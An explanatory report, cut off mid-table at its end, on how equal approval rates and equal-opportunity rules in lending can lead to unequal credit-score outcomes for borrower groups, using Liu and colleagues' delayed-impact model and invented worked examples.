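# Decision fairness and outcome fairness in lending: why equal approval rates can produce unequal results for borrowers

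## What is the difference between a fair loan decision and a fair result?

Fairness in lending concerns how lenders and their scoring systems treat different groups of people, such as racial groups or men and women. It can be checked when the decision is made, by looking at who got a loan, or later, when some borrowers have repaid and others have fallen behind, by looking at how each group fared. These two checks can lead to different conclusions about whether the lending was fair.

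Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that 100 people from each of two groups apply to the same lender, which approves 70 from each. Group A has lower credit scores on average, and about 27 of its 70 borrowers later default (roughly, stop paying), compared with about 7 in group B. The lender has treated the groups identically by approval count, but 63 borrowers in group B end up with a repaid loan on their record, compared with 43 in group A, and nearly four times as many people in group A have a default on theirs.

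Here, *decision fairness* is about whom the lender approves, while *outcome fairness* is about how those approvals and refusals affect borrowers, for example through their later credit scores, debt or wealth. The lender in the example passes one simple test of decision fairness. The 27 defaults matter to the borrowers as well as the lender because of how credit records work.

### How a loan enters the credit record

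Most lenders in the United States start with a credit score. FICO (2026), the company behind the most widely used one, describes it as a number, generally between 300 and 850, that summarises a person's credit risk. A higher score means lower risk. Many lenders approve applicants above a cutoff more or less automatically. Each lender sets its own standard, and most also consider factors the score leaves out, such as income. The score affects the loan's interest rate and size as well as whether it is approved.

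The main commercial credit scores come from statistical models that predict whether a person will default in the next 24 months (Gibbs, Guttman-Kenney and colleagues, 2023, *Consumer Credit Reporting Data*). "Default" in these models typically means falling 90 days behind on a debt. A borrower who is 30 days late is delinquent but has not yet defaulted in this sense.

A default rate of 27 in 70, or 39%, is realistic at the low end of the credit score scale. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, followed a large sample of American credit files through the decade around the 2007–2009 financial crisis. Within two years, 22% of people in the "near prime" score band defaulted, 44% in the "subprime" band below it, and 68% in the lowest band, "deep subprime". These rates count default on any debt by anyone with a file in the band, so they don't predict how one lender's newly approved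 customers would behave. But they show that default rates in neighbouring bands can differ by 22 to 24 percentage points, not far below the gap of about 29 points between the two groups in the example.

Lenders typically report each borrower's payments every month to one or more of three credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. The borrower's next credit score is based on the bureaus' files, and the next lender uses that score. FICO gives payment history about 35% of the weight in its score, more than any other factor. According to Gibbs and colleagues, most negative entries can stay on file for up to seven years, while an account the borrower paid off and closed generally stays for up to ten. So a repaid loan tends to help the borrower's next application, and a default hurts it. This report calls that effect *score feedback*.

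Two features of the system matter later on. The models make no distinction between a borrower who defaulted after a mass layoff and one who was careless with money. And people may need credit in order to build credit: an applicant whom the lender refuses avoids the risk of default, but also loses the chance to add a repaid loan to the file. (The application itself usually costs a few points.)

How a loan changes a borrower's credit score also depends on what lenders report. Reporting is mostly voluntary, and the rules on it change. FICO attributed a two-point drop in the average American score, to 715, partly to student-loan delinquencies reappearing in credit files.

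### Two rules for a fair decision

The first rule is *equal approval rates*, which computer scientists call demographic parity. A group's approval rate is the share of its applicants who get a loan, and the rule requires

$$\Pr(\text{approved} \mid \text{group A}) = \Pr(\text{approved} \mid \text{group B}).$$

If 200 people apply from group B and 50 from group A, a lender that approves 140 from group B must approve 35 from group A for both approval rates to be 70%.

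*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) raises two objections to requiring equal approval rates across groups. A lender could meet the requirement by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages matched. This can happen without ill will if the lender has little data on one group. The requirement can also forbid a lender from approving exactly the people who would repay. If 80% of one group and 50% of the other would repay, approving all of them and no one else would produce unequal approval rates.

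Their alternative, *equal opportunity*, compares only the applicants who would repay:

$$\Pr(\text{approved} \mid \text{would repay, group A}) = \Pr(\text{approved} \mid \text{would repay, group B}).$$

One fairness rule requires a lender to have the same "true positive rate" for each group, meaning that it approves the same share of the applicants who would repay. If 80 of 100 applicants in group B would repay and 50 of 100 in group A would, a lender that approves 72 of the 80 must also approve 45 of the 50, which is 90% in each case. The overall approval rates can still differ. A stricter version, equalised odds, also requires equal approval rates among the applicants who would default.

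Equal opportunity is a rule about decisions, not results, because it uses repayment only to identify who should have received a loan. It ignores how the loan then affects anyone's finances, and it places no requirement on the treatment of applicants who will default, even though a loan is most likely to damage their credit scores. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) makes the general criticism that the standard fairness criteria consider how favourable decisions are distributed but leave out their consequences. The criteria assume, in effect, that a favourable decision is equally valuable to everyone who receives it.

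### Calibration, and what the lender never sees

A lender can check whether approval rates are equal by counting. Equal opportunity is harder to check because nobody knows which refused applicants would have repaid. In the opening example, the lender observes 63 repaid loans in group B and 43 in group A. If none of the 30 people refused in group B would have repaid, the lender approved 100% of that group's good borrowers. If all 30 would have repaid, it approved 63 of 93, or 68%. For group A, the share could be anywhere from 59% to 100%. The lender therefore can't tell from its own records whether its approvals satisfy equal opportunity or badly violate it, or which group a violation favors.

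A lender can see whether applicants repay only if it approved them, which is known as the *selective labels* problem. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) includes this problem in its lending simulator, where refused applicants generate no repayment data.

One way around the gap is to rely on the score. A score is *calibrated* across groups if people with the same score repay at the same rate whatever their group. Say that 80% of applicants with a score of 640 repay. With a calibrated score that holds in group A and in group B alike, and every 100 applicants at 640 count as 80 expected repayers, whether or not the lender approved them. (A common textbook definition asks for more, namely that a forecast of 80% should come true 80% of the time. A credit score is a ranking, with no probability printed on it, so the comparison across groups is the part that carries over.)

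Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, the paper that set off much of the work on fairness after the decision, make this assumption. They write a group's true positive rate as

$$\text{TPR}_j = \frac{\sum_x \pi_j(x)\,\rho(x)\,\tau_j(x)}{\sum_x \pi_j(x)\,\rho(x)},$$

where $\pi_j(x)$ is the share of group $j$ with score $x$, $\tau_j(x)$ is the chance that the lender approves someone in that group with that score, and $\rho(x)$ is the repayment probability. The bottom line adds up the group's expected repayers, and the top line adds up the ones who get a loan. Calibration shows up in the notation: $\rho(x)$ has no group label.

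The formula doesn't solve the problem of selective labels. A lender that has never approved anyone below 620 has no repayment data of its own to estimate $\rho(x)$ at 580, so it must extrapolate or use someone else's data.

Calibration also does not make the two groups' results equal. The score in the opening example could be perfectly calibrated, but if group A has lower scores, approving 70% of the group means lending to people who are less likely to repay, so more of them default. Hardt and colleagues note that calibration does not guarantee equalised odds either, citing a proof by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan.

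### What counts as a fair result

In much of the machine-learning literature, "outcome fairness" instead means the fairness of an algorithm's output, as opposed to the fairness of the procedure that produced it. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026), a paper on credit decisions, counts equal approval rates, equalised odds and calibration as outcome fairness. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) measures it by the gap in equalised odds. *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024) includes equal precision as one version, which requires that the same share of people predicted to repay actually do so in each group. These are all forms of decision fairness as this report uses the term, though equal precision is close to outcome fairness because it compares default rates among approved borrowers.

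Outcome fairness, as used here, requires a measure of how borrowers fare, and the choice of measure can determine whether lending appears to help or harm a group. Liu and colleagues use the credit score, which in their model rises when a borrower repays and falls when a borrower defaults. A group's result is the average change across all its members. Palit and colleagues use wealth, which in their model rises when a borrower repays and stays the same after a default. Of the 70 borrowers in group A, 43 repay and 27 default. Measured by wealth, 43 borrowers gain and none lose, so the lending can only have helped. Measured by credit score, 43 gain and 27 lose, and the group's average may well fall. Neither measure is a mistake, but reporting only one builds in an assumption about whether a default can harm a borrower.

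Results could also be compared by default rates or debt. Both depend on the terms of the loan, which approval rates ignore. Two people can both be approved at very different interest rates. *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination* (2025) therefore treats loan terms as separate decisions with their own effects on what happens to the loan. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) makes a similar point with a more abstract model, in which people adjust their behaviour to the system that classifies them and the designer may vary how much is at stake in a decision. The designer can then satisfy statistical tests that otherwise conflict, but the disparity moves from the decisions to their consequences.

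A measure of results also needs to include refused applicants. Liu and colleagues treat these applicants' credit scores as unchanged, so by their measure, a lender does group A no harm by turning most of it away. The harm shows only when the two groups are compared, as group B's scores rise and the gap widens.

Whether a result is fair can also depend on the period over which it is measured. For example, a default weighs heavily on a borrower's credit score at first, less as it ages, and not at all once it drops off the file. Liu and colleagues look one round ahead, partly because the wider economy may matter more than the lender's choices over longer periods. Other researchers add up results over many rounds. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes one such standard, "return parity", under which two groups should expect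 roughly the same total reward over time.

Finally, "equal results" can mean equal changes or equal end states. Suppose group A starts with an average score of 600 and group B with 700, and a year of lending raises both by 10 points. The changes are equal, but the groups are still 100 points apart, at 610 and 710. A gap of this size is realistic. In *Discussant Comments*, Bogan (2025) summarises a study of linked US records and gives the average difference between Black and white Americans as about 100 points. Liu and colleagues measure changes, while Palit and colleagues ask whether the two groups end up equally wealthy, which they call equality of outcome. If the groups start out unequal, reaching that outcome requires unequal changes.

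Equal changes in credit score can mean unequal changes in predicted default risk. Gibbs and colleagues point out that a fall from 800 to 700 means a much smaller rise in predicted default than a fall from 600 to 500. A ten-point change therefore affects predicted risk more for a group that starts at 600 than for one that starts at 800.

Equality may also be the wrong target. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) scores a lending rule by its average effect on each group and allows for different principles of justice, including making the effects as equal as possible and making the worse-off group's effect as good as possible. Suppose one policy raises both groups' scores by 2 points, and another raises group A's by 5 and group B's by 9. The first policy is better under the first principle, but the second policy is better under the second principle because group A gains more, even though it falls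 further behind group B.

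## How can equal approval rates lead to unequal results?

In the opening example, group A repaid 43 loans and defaulted on 27. Whether that leaves the group better or worse off depends on how many points a repayment adds to a credit score and how many a default takes away. Liu and colleagues built a small model that adds up these changes for a whole group. It covers one round of lending, in which a lender approves some people, those people repay or default, and their scores change.

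### From one loan to a group's average

The central formula is

$$\Delta\mu_j = \sum_x \pi_j(x)\,\tau_j(x)\,\Delta(x).$$

The left side, $\Delta\mu_j$, is the average change in credit score across group $j$ (A or B). The sign $\sum_x$ means that what follows is calculated for every possible score $x$ and the results are added up. The share of the group at each score, $\pi_j(x)$, and the chance of approval there, $\tau_j(x)$, are the same as in the equal-opportunity formula. The new symbol, $\Delta(x)$, is the number of points that a borrower with score $x$ can expect to gain or lose by taking the loan.

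Suppose 20% of a group has a certain score, the lender approves half of them, and those borrowers gain 30 points on average. They then add 0.2 × 0.5 × 30 = 3 points to the group's average change in score. This average is per member of the group, not per borrower, because it includes refused applicants, whose change is counted as zero.

The expected change depends on the repayment probability, $\rho(x)$, or $p$ for short. In their simulations, Liu and colleagues add 75 points for a repayment and subtract 150 for a default, which gives

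$$\Delta = 75p - 150(1-p) = 225p - 150.$$

If ten borrowers each have a 70% chance of repaying, on average seven will repay and gain 75 points each, and three will default and lose 150 each. The group gains 525 points and loses 450, a net gain of 75, or 7.5 per borrower. The values 75 and 150 are modelling choices, not estimates from credit files, and some of the harm described below depends on them.

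Because the model assumes a calibrated score, neither $\rho$ nor $\Delta$ depends on the group. Any difference in the groups' results must come from how scores are distributed within each group or from whom the lender approves.

### Two break-even points

A loan raises the borrower's expected score only if $225p - 150$ is above zero, which happens when $p$ is above 2/3, the borrower's break-even point.

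The lender has its own. If it loses 4 on a default for every 1 it gains on a repayment, its expected profit on a loan is

$$u = p - 4(1-p) = 5p - 4,$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above 4/5. The lender's point is higher because a default can cost it the money it lent, while a repayment earns it only the interest. Under the *profit-maximising rule*, the lender approves everyone above 4/5 and nobody below, with the same cutoff for both groups.

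For people with a repayment probability between 2/3 and 4/5, a loan would raise their scores on average, but the lender would lose money, so it turns them down. With the ten borrowers above, the lender would gain 7 from repayments and lose 12 from defaults. A fairness rule could help this group on average if it pushed the lender to approve people with slightly lower repayment probabilities than it otherwise would, but three of the ten would still default and lose 150 points each.

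When the chance of repayment is below 2/3, a loan is bad for both the lender and the borrower in expectation. A profit-maximising lender won't make such loans as long as its break-even point is higher than the borrower's, so in the model its rule can't lower a group's average score. But if a lender charged so much interest that it lost only 1.5 on a default for every 1 it gained on a repayment, it would break even at 60%. Its loans to borrowers between 60% and 2/3 would then be profitable but would lower those borrowers' expected scores.

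### A worked example

Suppose all applicants fall into four score bands. The figures are invented and deliberately lopsided, with most of group A in the bottom band. One unit of profit is what the lender earns on one repaid loan.

| Repayment probability | Borrower's expected score change | Lender's expected profit | Group A, people per 100 | Group B, people per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | +63.75 | +0.75 | 5 | 40 |
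| 0.85 | +41.25 | +0.25 | 15 | 30 |
| 0.70 | +7.50 | −0.50 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.40 | −60.00 | −2.00 | 60 | 10 |

With no fairness rule, the lender approves the top two bands, which contain 20% of group A and 70% of group B. Group A's average score rises by about 9.4 points (0.05 × 63.75 + 0.15 × 41.25), and group B's rises by 37.9. Group B gains about four times as much, mainly because a much larger share of its members get a loan.

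If a lender must approve both groups at the same rate, it can still choose that rate, and it will choose the most profitable one. Within each group, it lends to applicants with the highest scores first, since for any given approval rate this is best for both its profit and the group's average score. When the approval rate covers only part of a score band, the lender picks applicants from that band at random. The most profitable common rate depends on group A's share of the applicants.

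| Rule | Approval rate, A and B | Average score change, A | Average score change, B | Defaults per 100 applicants, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-maximising | 20% and 70% | +9.4 | +37.9 | 2.5 and 6.5 |
| Equal rates, A is 10% of applicants | 70% and 70% | −7.1 | +37.9 | 26.5 and 6.5 |
| Equal rates, A is 50% of applicants | 40% and 40% | +10.9 | +25.5 | 8.5 and 2 |
| Equal rates, A is 70% of applicants | 20% and 20% | +9.4 | +12.8 | 2.5 and 1 |

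The second row resembles the report's opening example. The lender makes 70 loans per 100 applicants in each group and expects 26.5 defaults in group A and 6.5 in group B. To reach 70% in group A, it has to approve all 40 people in the top three bands and 30 from the bottom band. Those 30 lower the group's average by 18 points, which is more than the other 40 raise it.

The lender picks the best available applicants in both groups and knows everyone's repayment probability exactly, but group A still ends up worse off than if it had received no loans. This harm is not caused by careless selection, which was Hardt, Price and Srebro's worry about equal approval rates.

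### Why the size of the group matters

Group A's result depends on how many people are in the group because a lender under an equal-approval rule can't change one group's approval rate without changing the other's.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, 100 from group A and 900 from group B, and approves 40% of each group. Raising this common rate by one percentage point adds one loan in group A and nine in group B. The new borrower in group A comes from the bottom band and costs the lender 2. The nine in group B come from the second band and earn it 0.25 each, or 2.25 in total. The lender gains 0.25 overall, so it keeps raising the rate until it reaches 70%, when it runs out of profitable applicants in group B.

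With 500 applicants from each group, the same step means five more loans in each group. The lender loses 10 on group A and earns 1.25 on group B, so it keeps the approval rate at 40%. The lender's choice switches when group A makes up one ninth of all applicants, because each additional loan to group A then comes with eight to group B, and the profit on those eight equals the loss on the one. Liu and colleagues prove the general version, in which the lender weights its profit on the next applicant in each group by the group's size.

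When group A is small, the lender's losses on loans that harm its members are minor compared with the profits from lending to group B. When group A is large, those losses would be too great, so the lender equalises approval rates mostly by approving fewer people in group B. Once group A exceeds 60% of applicants, its members get exactly the loans they would have got without the rule, and the lender equalises the rates entirely by refusing people in group B whom it would otherwise have approved.

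The choice of a common approval rate can have little effect on the lender's profit. With 100 applicants from group A and 900 from group B, the lender expects a profit of 345 with no fairness rule, 275 at a common rate of 70%, and 267.5 at a common rate of 40%. Choosing 40% over 70% lowers its profit by 7.5, or less than 3%, but group A's average rises by 10.9 points instead of falling by 7.1. Group B gains less at the lower rate, 25.5 points instead of 37.9.

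### The outcome curve

Liu and colleagues plot these results as an *outcome curve*, with a group's approval rate on the horizontal axis and its average score change on the vertical axis. Each point assumes that the lender approves applicants in order from the highest score down.

For group A in the example, the curve starts at zero, because a lender that approves nobody changes nobody's score. It rises steeply through the top band, to 3.2 points at an approval rate of 5%, and a little less steeply through the second, to 9.4 points at 20%. It is nearly flat over the third band and peaks at 10.9 points at 40%. After that, it falls by 0.6 points for each additional percentage point of approvals. It crosses zero at about 58% and reaches −7.1 points at 70% and −25.1 if the lender approves everybody.

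The curve rises and then falls because its slope at any point is the expected score change of the next applicant approved. The lender approves applicants in order from most to least likely to repay, so the first approvals raise the average a lot and later ones raise it less. Once the next applicant's repayment probability drops below 2/3, their expected score change is negative, so that approval and every later one lower the average.

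The curve shows two kinds of harm. *Active harm* means that lending lowers the group's average score. For group A, this happens at any approval rate above about 58%. *Relative harm* means that the group does worse than it would have done under the profit-maximising rule. That rule raises group A's average by 9.4 points, so relative harm occurs at approval rates below 20% or above 42.5%, where the gain is smaller than that. For example, a lender whose fairness policy led it to approve 50% of group A could truthfully report that the group's average score rose afterwards by 4.9 points, but the group would have gained nearly twice as much under the profit-maximising rule.

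At approval rates between 20% and 42.5%, group A does better than under the profit-maximising rule, but by at most 1.5 points. Its largest possible loss, which occurs if the lender approves everyone, is more than 34 points. This imbalance results from the invented figures. A group with more people between the two break-even points would have more to gain.

Group B's curve peaks at 39.4 points, at an approval rate of 90%, and is still at 33.4 when the lender approves everyone. No approval rate does group B active harm. At a common approval rate of 70%, group B still gains from each extra loan, while group A's losses from extra loans begin well below that rate.

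The effect of high approval rates on group A depends on how much scores rise after a repayment and fall after a default. At a 70% approval rate, group A has 43.5 expected repayments and 26.5 expected defaults per 100 applicants. Its average score falls only if a default lowers a score by more than about 1.6 times as much as a repayment raises it, or 123 points if a repayment adds 75. Liu and colleagues set the ratio at 2. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a simpler lending model with ten score levels, in which a borrower moves up one level after repaying and down one after defaulting. With equal steps, a borrower with a 50% chance of repaying has an expected change of zero. If equal steps are applied to the four bands, group A's average change still rises and then falls as approvals increase, but it never drops below zero, even with everyone approved. At a 70% approval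 rate, the group gains an average of 0.17 of a level, slightly more than the 0.15 it gains under the profit-maximising rule.

The effect of a refusal on an applicant's score matters less. Liu and colleagues assume that a refusal leaves the score unchanged, but they also show how to include a penalty. If every refusal took 5 points off the applicant's score, group A's curve would start at −5 instead of zero, so a lender that approved nobody would be doing active harm. The best approval rate would still be 40%, because a loss of 5 points is much smaller than the expected loss of 60 from a loan in the bottom band.

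### Where unequal results come from

In the example, the groups' results differ only because the people the lender approves in group A are, on the whole, less likely to repay. The model excludes other causes by assumption, but real lending can involve several at once.

The mix of borrowers can make results unequal even without a fairness rule. Under the profit-maximising rule, both groups face the same cutoff, yet 12.5% of approved borrowers in group A default, compared with 9.3% in group B, because more of group A's borrowers are just above the cutoff. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) explains it with a lender that predicts risk perfectly and approves everyone whose risk of default is under 10%. Each group's default rate is then the average risk of its approved members, and these averages usually differ.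 An equal-approval rule adds to the effect when it pushes the two groups' cutoffs apart. When 70% of each group is approved, 38% of group A's borrowers default, while group B's default rate is still 9.3%.

Results can also differ when people with the same score repay at different rates. Suppose that members of group A in the third band repay 60% of the time, not 70%. They then lose 15 points on average from a loan instead of gaining 7.5. A common approval rate of 40% would raise group A's average by only 6.4 points, less than the 9.4 it gains under the profit-maximising rule, so a policy that looked like an improvement would do relative harm. When Coots and colleagues trained a risk model on one online lender's data, it made errors of this kind, underestimating risk for Black borrowers and overestimating it for women.

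The same event can also change borrowers' scores by different amounts, whereas the model takes 150 points off everyone who defaults. The New York Fed's *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (2025) used credit files from 2016 to 2019 to measure how borrowers' scores changed when a student loan was first reported as 90 or more days overdue. Scores fell by an average of 87 points for borrowers who started below 620, 143 points for those between 620 and 659, and 171 points for those at 760 or above.

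These figures weaken the model's more pessimistic result. The bottom band in the example has a default rate of 60%, which in real credit files would place it well below 620. If a default there lowers a score by 87 points instead of 150, the expected loss from a loan in that band shrinks from 60 points to about 22. Group A's average change at a 70% approval rate then goes from −7.1 to +4.2, so the active harm becomes relative harm. This substitution is tentative, because the figures cover only one type of debt and don't measure how much a repayment raises a score at different levels. A smaller drop in points is also not necessarily less harmful, because each point corresponds to a larger change in predicted default risk at lower scores.

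Finally, an approval rate counts only the people who applied, whereas the model assumes that the lender makes a decision about everyone in each group. Suppose instead that 80 of every 100 people in group B apply and only 40 of every 100 in group A, and the lender approves 70% of each group's applicants. Group B gets 56 loans per 100 people and group A gets 28, even though the approval rates are equal. Whether this hurts group A depends on who doesn't apply. People who would have defaulted avoid a drop in their scores, but when people who would have repaid don't apply, the group misses out on gains, and the lender's approval rates don't reflect that loss.

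Differences in application rates don't seem to explain much of the inequality in American consumer credit as a whole. The Federal Reserve's *Credit* (2026), a chapter of its report on household finances, found that Black and Hispanic adults applied at rates similar to those of White and Asian adults. But 54% of Black applicants said a lender had refused them or approved less than they asked for, more than twice the share among White applicants.

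Small businesses give more reason for concern. The Federal Reserve Banks' *2026 Firms in Focus* (2026), based on a survey of firms with employees, classes a firm as "discouraged" if it didn't apply for financing because it expected to be refused. Among firms that hadn't applied, discouragement was the main reason for 32% of Black-owned firms and 8% of White-owned firms, according to the National Bankers Association's *Addressing The Capital Gap* (2026). These percentages cover only non-applicants, so they don't show that Black-owned firms apply less often overall, and the association describes minority owners as applying at high rates. But a lender that compares approval rates leaves out owners who wanted credit and didn't apply, and these owners make up a larger share of non-applicants among Black-owned firms.

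## When does an equal-approval rule help the disadvantaged group, and when does it harm it?

In the four-band example, requiring equal approval rates raised group A's average score by 10.9 points when the group made up half of the applicants, and lowered it by 7.1 points when it made up a tenth. Liu and colleagues prove results about when each outcome occurs, both under this rule and under equal opportunity. They compare both rules with what a profit-maximising lender would do without them, so their results begin with that lender.

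### What a lender does without a fairness rule

According to their Proposition 3.1, the profit-maximising rule never causes active harm if every loan the lender expects to profit from also raises the borrower's expected score. The lender then makes no loans that lower a borrower's expected score, so the group's average can't fall.

The condition comes down to comparing break-even points. A lender that loses $L$ on a default for every 1 it gains on a repayment breaks even at a repayment probability of

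$$p = \frac{L}{1+L},$$

so a ratio of 4 gives 4/5. The same formula works for borrowers. A default costs them twice as many points as a repayment adds, and a ratio of 2 gives 2/3. Proposition 3.1 therefore applies to any lender whose loss-to-profit ratio is above 2.

That is a safer assumption for cheap loans than for expensive ones. Leaving aside running costs, suppose a lender lends $100, earns $25 in interest if the borrower repays, and loses the $100 if the borrower defaults. Its ratio of loss to gain is 4. But if defaulting borrowers typically repay half the loan first, the lender loses only $50 and its ratio is 2, the same as the borrower's. If it then charges more than $25, some of its profitable loans will lower the borrower's expected score.

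In the four-band example, a lender with a ratio of 0.5 would break even at a repayment probability of 1/3. Even the bottom band, where 40% repay, would be profitable, so profit alone would lead the lender to approve everybody. Group A's average score would fall by 25.1 points, the worst result on its outcome curve, while group B's would rise by 33.4. Neither test of decision fairness would detect the harm to group A, because approving 100% of each group satisfies both equal approval rates and equal opportunity.

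The condition can also fail because of how scores respond to loans. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) extends the same model and tests several values for the number of points a repayment adds to a borrower's score. If a repayment adds 37.5 points instead of 75, the borrower's break-even point rises from 2/3 to 4/5, which equals the break-even point of a lender with a ratio of 4.

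They also simulate an extreme case in which a repayment adds nothing to the borrower's score, a default still costs 150 points, and the lender breaks even at a 50% repayment probability. Every loan with any risk of default then lowers the borrower's expected score. As they gave more weight to fairness, the simulated lender approved more Black applicants, and the group's average repayment probability fell. The lender's decisions still became more accurate, because borrowers who defaulted dropped below the cutoff and the lender correctly refused more of them when it applied the same cutoff again. Better accuracy after a fairness rule is therefore not evidence that the rule helped borrowers.

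### When equal approval rates help

Under Corollary 3.2, an equal-approval rule can produce a better result for group A than profit-seeking if, without the rule, the lender would approve a larger share of group B than of group A and would refuse some people in group A whom a loan would help on average. When both conditions hold, the rule improves group A's result as long as group A's share of the population falls within a certain range.

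The rule benefits only applicants between the two break-even points, who make up group A's third band in the four-band example. The lender loses money on them, so it approves them only if that lets it keep enough profitable loans in group B. In the example, this happens when group A makes up between one ninth and three fifths of applicants.

### When equal approval rates harm

Below one ninth, the rule does active harm, and Corollary 3.3 is the general version of this result. It assumes that group A's average score would fall if the lender approved the group at the rate it would choose for group B without any rule. In the example, that rate is 70%, and the assumption holds. Under this assumption, there is always some population share $g_0$ below which equal approval rates cause active harm:

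$$g_0 = \frac{u_B}{u_B + \ell_A}.$$

Here $u_B$ is the lender's expected profit on the next applicant in group B, and $\ell_A$ is its expected loss on the next applicant in group A. Both are calculated at the approval rate where group A's average change reaches zero. In the example, that rate is about 58%, $u_B = 0.25$ and $\ell_A = 2$, so $g_0 = 0.25/2.25 = 1/9$.

In the formula, active harm depends on both group size and how much the lender earns from its next applicants in group B. The more it earns from them, the larger group A can be and still suffer active harm, because lowering the common approval rate would cost the lender more.

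A lender may not have to equalise approval rates completely. Liu and colleagues also consider a lender that is penalised for any gap between them. As the penalty grows, group A's approval rate moves from its level without a rule towards its level under the full rule, and along the way it can pass through the rates that are best for the group.

In one example, a lender has 100 applicants from group A and 900 from group B, and pays a fixed penalty for each percentage point of difference between their approval rates. Raising group A's rate by one point costs the lender 0.5 in the third band and 2 in the bottom band. If the penalty is between 0.5 and 2 per point, the lender approves group A's third band but not its bottom band. It then lends to 40% of group A and 70% of group B, and their average scores rise by 10.9 and 37.9 points. If the penalty is above 2, the lender also approves applicants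 from group A's bottom band until the approval rates are equal, and group A's average score falls by 7.1 points. In this example, a moderate penalty helps group A and a heavy one harms it, while group B's result is the same in both cases.

### What changes under equal opportunity

Equal opportunity requires the lender to approve the same share of each group's expected repayers. Group A has 55.5 expected repayers per 100 people and group B has 81.5. Without a fairness rule, the lender approves 32% of the expected repayers in group A and 78% of those in group B.

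If group A makes up a tenth of applicants, the most profitable way to equalise these shares is to set both at about 57%. The lender then approves 40% of group A and about 50% of group B, which raises group A's average score by 10.9 points and group B's by 29.5. In the same population, equal approval rates led the lender to approve 70% of each group and lowered group A's average score.

The lender stops earlier under equal opportunity than under equal approval rates because going further into group A's bottom band costs it more. With 100 applicants from group A and 900 from group B, raising the share of repayers approved in each group by one percentage point means approving 0.56 more expected repayers in group A. Only 40% of the bottom band repay, so this takes about 1.4 loans and costs the lender 2.8. The matching 8.6 loans in group B earn only 2.2, so the lender loses money overall. Under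 equal approval rates, raising the approval rate in both groups by one point earned a small profit, so the lender kept going.

The table shows how group A fares under each rule as its share of applicants changes. Without a fairness rule, the lender approves 20% of the group whatever its share, and the group's average rises by 9.4 points.

| Group A's share of applicants | Equal approval rates: approval rate for A | Average score change, A | Equal opportunity: approval rate for A | Average score change, A |
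|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70% | −7.1 | 69% | −6.7 |
| 10% | 70% | −7.1 | 40% | +10.9 |
| 30% | 40% | +10.9 | 40% | +10.9 |
| 50% | 40% | +10.9 | 32% | +10.3 |
| 70% | 20% | +9.4 | 20% | +9.4 |

Equal opportunity can also cause active harm by leading to too much lending (Corollary 3.4), as the 5% row shows. As with equal approval rates, this happens only if group A is small. The lender must also be approving such a high share of group B's expected repayers that matching it would push group A's average change below zero. In the example, that change reaches zero when the lender approves 70% of group A's expected repayers, which is less than the 78% the lender would choose for group B.

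When group A's share is between about 8% and 11%, as in the 10% row, equal opportunity helps group A while equal approval rates harm it. Corollary 3.5 proves that such a range exists in a simplified case. It assumes that the two groups' scores have the same distribution except that group B's is shifted upwards, that the repayment probability rises linearly with the score, and that approving everyone in group A with an above-average score would raise the group's average.

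In that case, group B has more expected repayers, so equal opportunity requires the lender to approve a larger share of group B than of group A. That takes the lender further down group B's list, where the next applicants are less profitable and offset fewer losses in group A. In this simplified case, equal opportunity raises group A's average whenever equal approval rates do.

This ranking doesn't always hold. Liu and colleagues found other cases in which equal approval rates help group A and equal opportunity harms it. Their analysis suggests that, outside simplified cases like this one, the two rules are hard to compare without knowing each group's full distribution of scores.

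### How equal opportunity can reduce lending to group A

Equal opportunity can even lead the lender to approve fewer people in group A than it would without a rule. For this to happen under Corollary 3.6, the lender must start out approving a smaller share of group A than of group B, but a larger share of group A's expected repayers than of group B's.

This combination can arise when group A contains both very safe and very risky people. Suppose, using the same bands, that 65 of every 100 people in group A have a 95% chance of repaying and the other 35 have a 40% chance. In group B, 70 have a 95% chance and 30 have a 70% chance. Without a rule, the lender approves only the safest band, which is 65% of group A and 70% of group B. But the people it refuses in group A are much less likely to repay than those it refuses in group B, so it already approves 82% of group A's expected repayers, compared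 with 76% of group B's.

To satisfy equal opportunity, the lender can either make loss-making loans in group B or give up profitable ones in group A. If group A is a tenth of applicants, giving up loans in group A is much cheaper, so the lender cuts that group's approval rate to about 61%. The group's average gain falls from 41.4 points to 38.6, which is relative harm caused by too little lending. Equal approval rates would cause about as much relative harm in this population, but through too much lending. The lender would approve five more people per 100 in group A, all from the risky band, and the group's average gain would fall to 38.4.

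With bands this coarse, the result depends on group size. If group A made up slightly more than half of applicants, the lender would expand lending to group B instead. When scores are spread smoothly, the lender always gives up some loans to group A, because its least profitable loans to that group earn almost nothing.

### The simulation on 2003 credit scores

Liu and colleagues then test the model on real score distributions, using 301,536 of TransUnion's TransRisk credit scores from 2003. The Federal Reserve Board had examined these scores in its *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007). They compare Black and white non-Hispanic borrowers, weighted at 18% and 82% based on national demographic data.

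"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" simulates two lenders, one that loses 4 times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan and one that loses 10 times as much. Equal approval rates lowered the Black group's average credit score at the first lender but not at the second. Equal opportunity, which equalises approval rates among borrowers who would repay, didn't lower the group's average at either lender. At the first lender, it changed the average by about as much as the profit-maximising rule did.

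The four-band example shows why the rule can do less damage when defaults cost the lender more. A stricter lender leaves out more people whom a loan would help, and it stops sooner when a rule makes it lend more. At a ratio of 10, the lender breaks even at a repayment rate of about 91%, so without a rule it approves only the top band, which is 5% of group A and 40% of group B. Group A's average rises by just 3.2 points. If the lender must equalise approval rates and group A is a tenth of applicants, it approves 40% of both groups and stops there, because approving more would lose it money on group B as well. Group A's average then rises by 10.9 points.

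The simulation combines measured and assumed quantities:

| Taken from data | Assumed |
|---|---|
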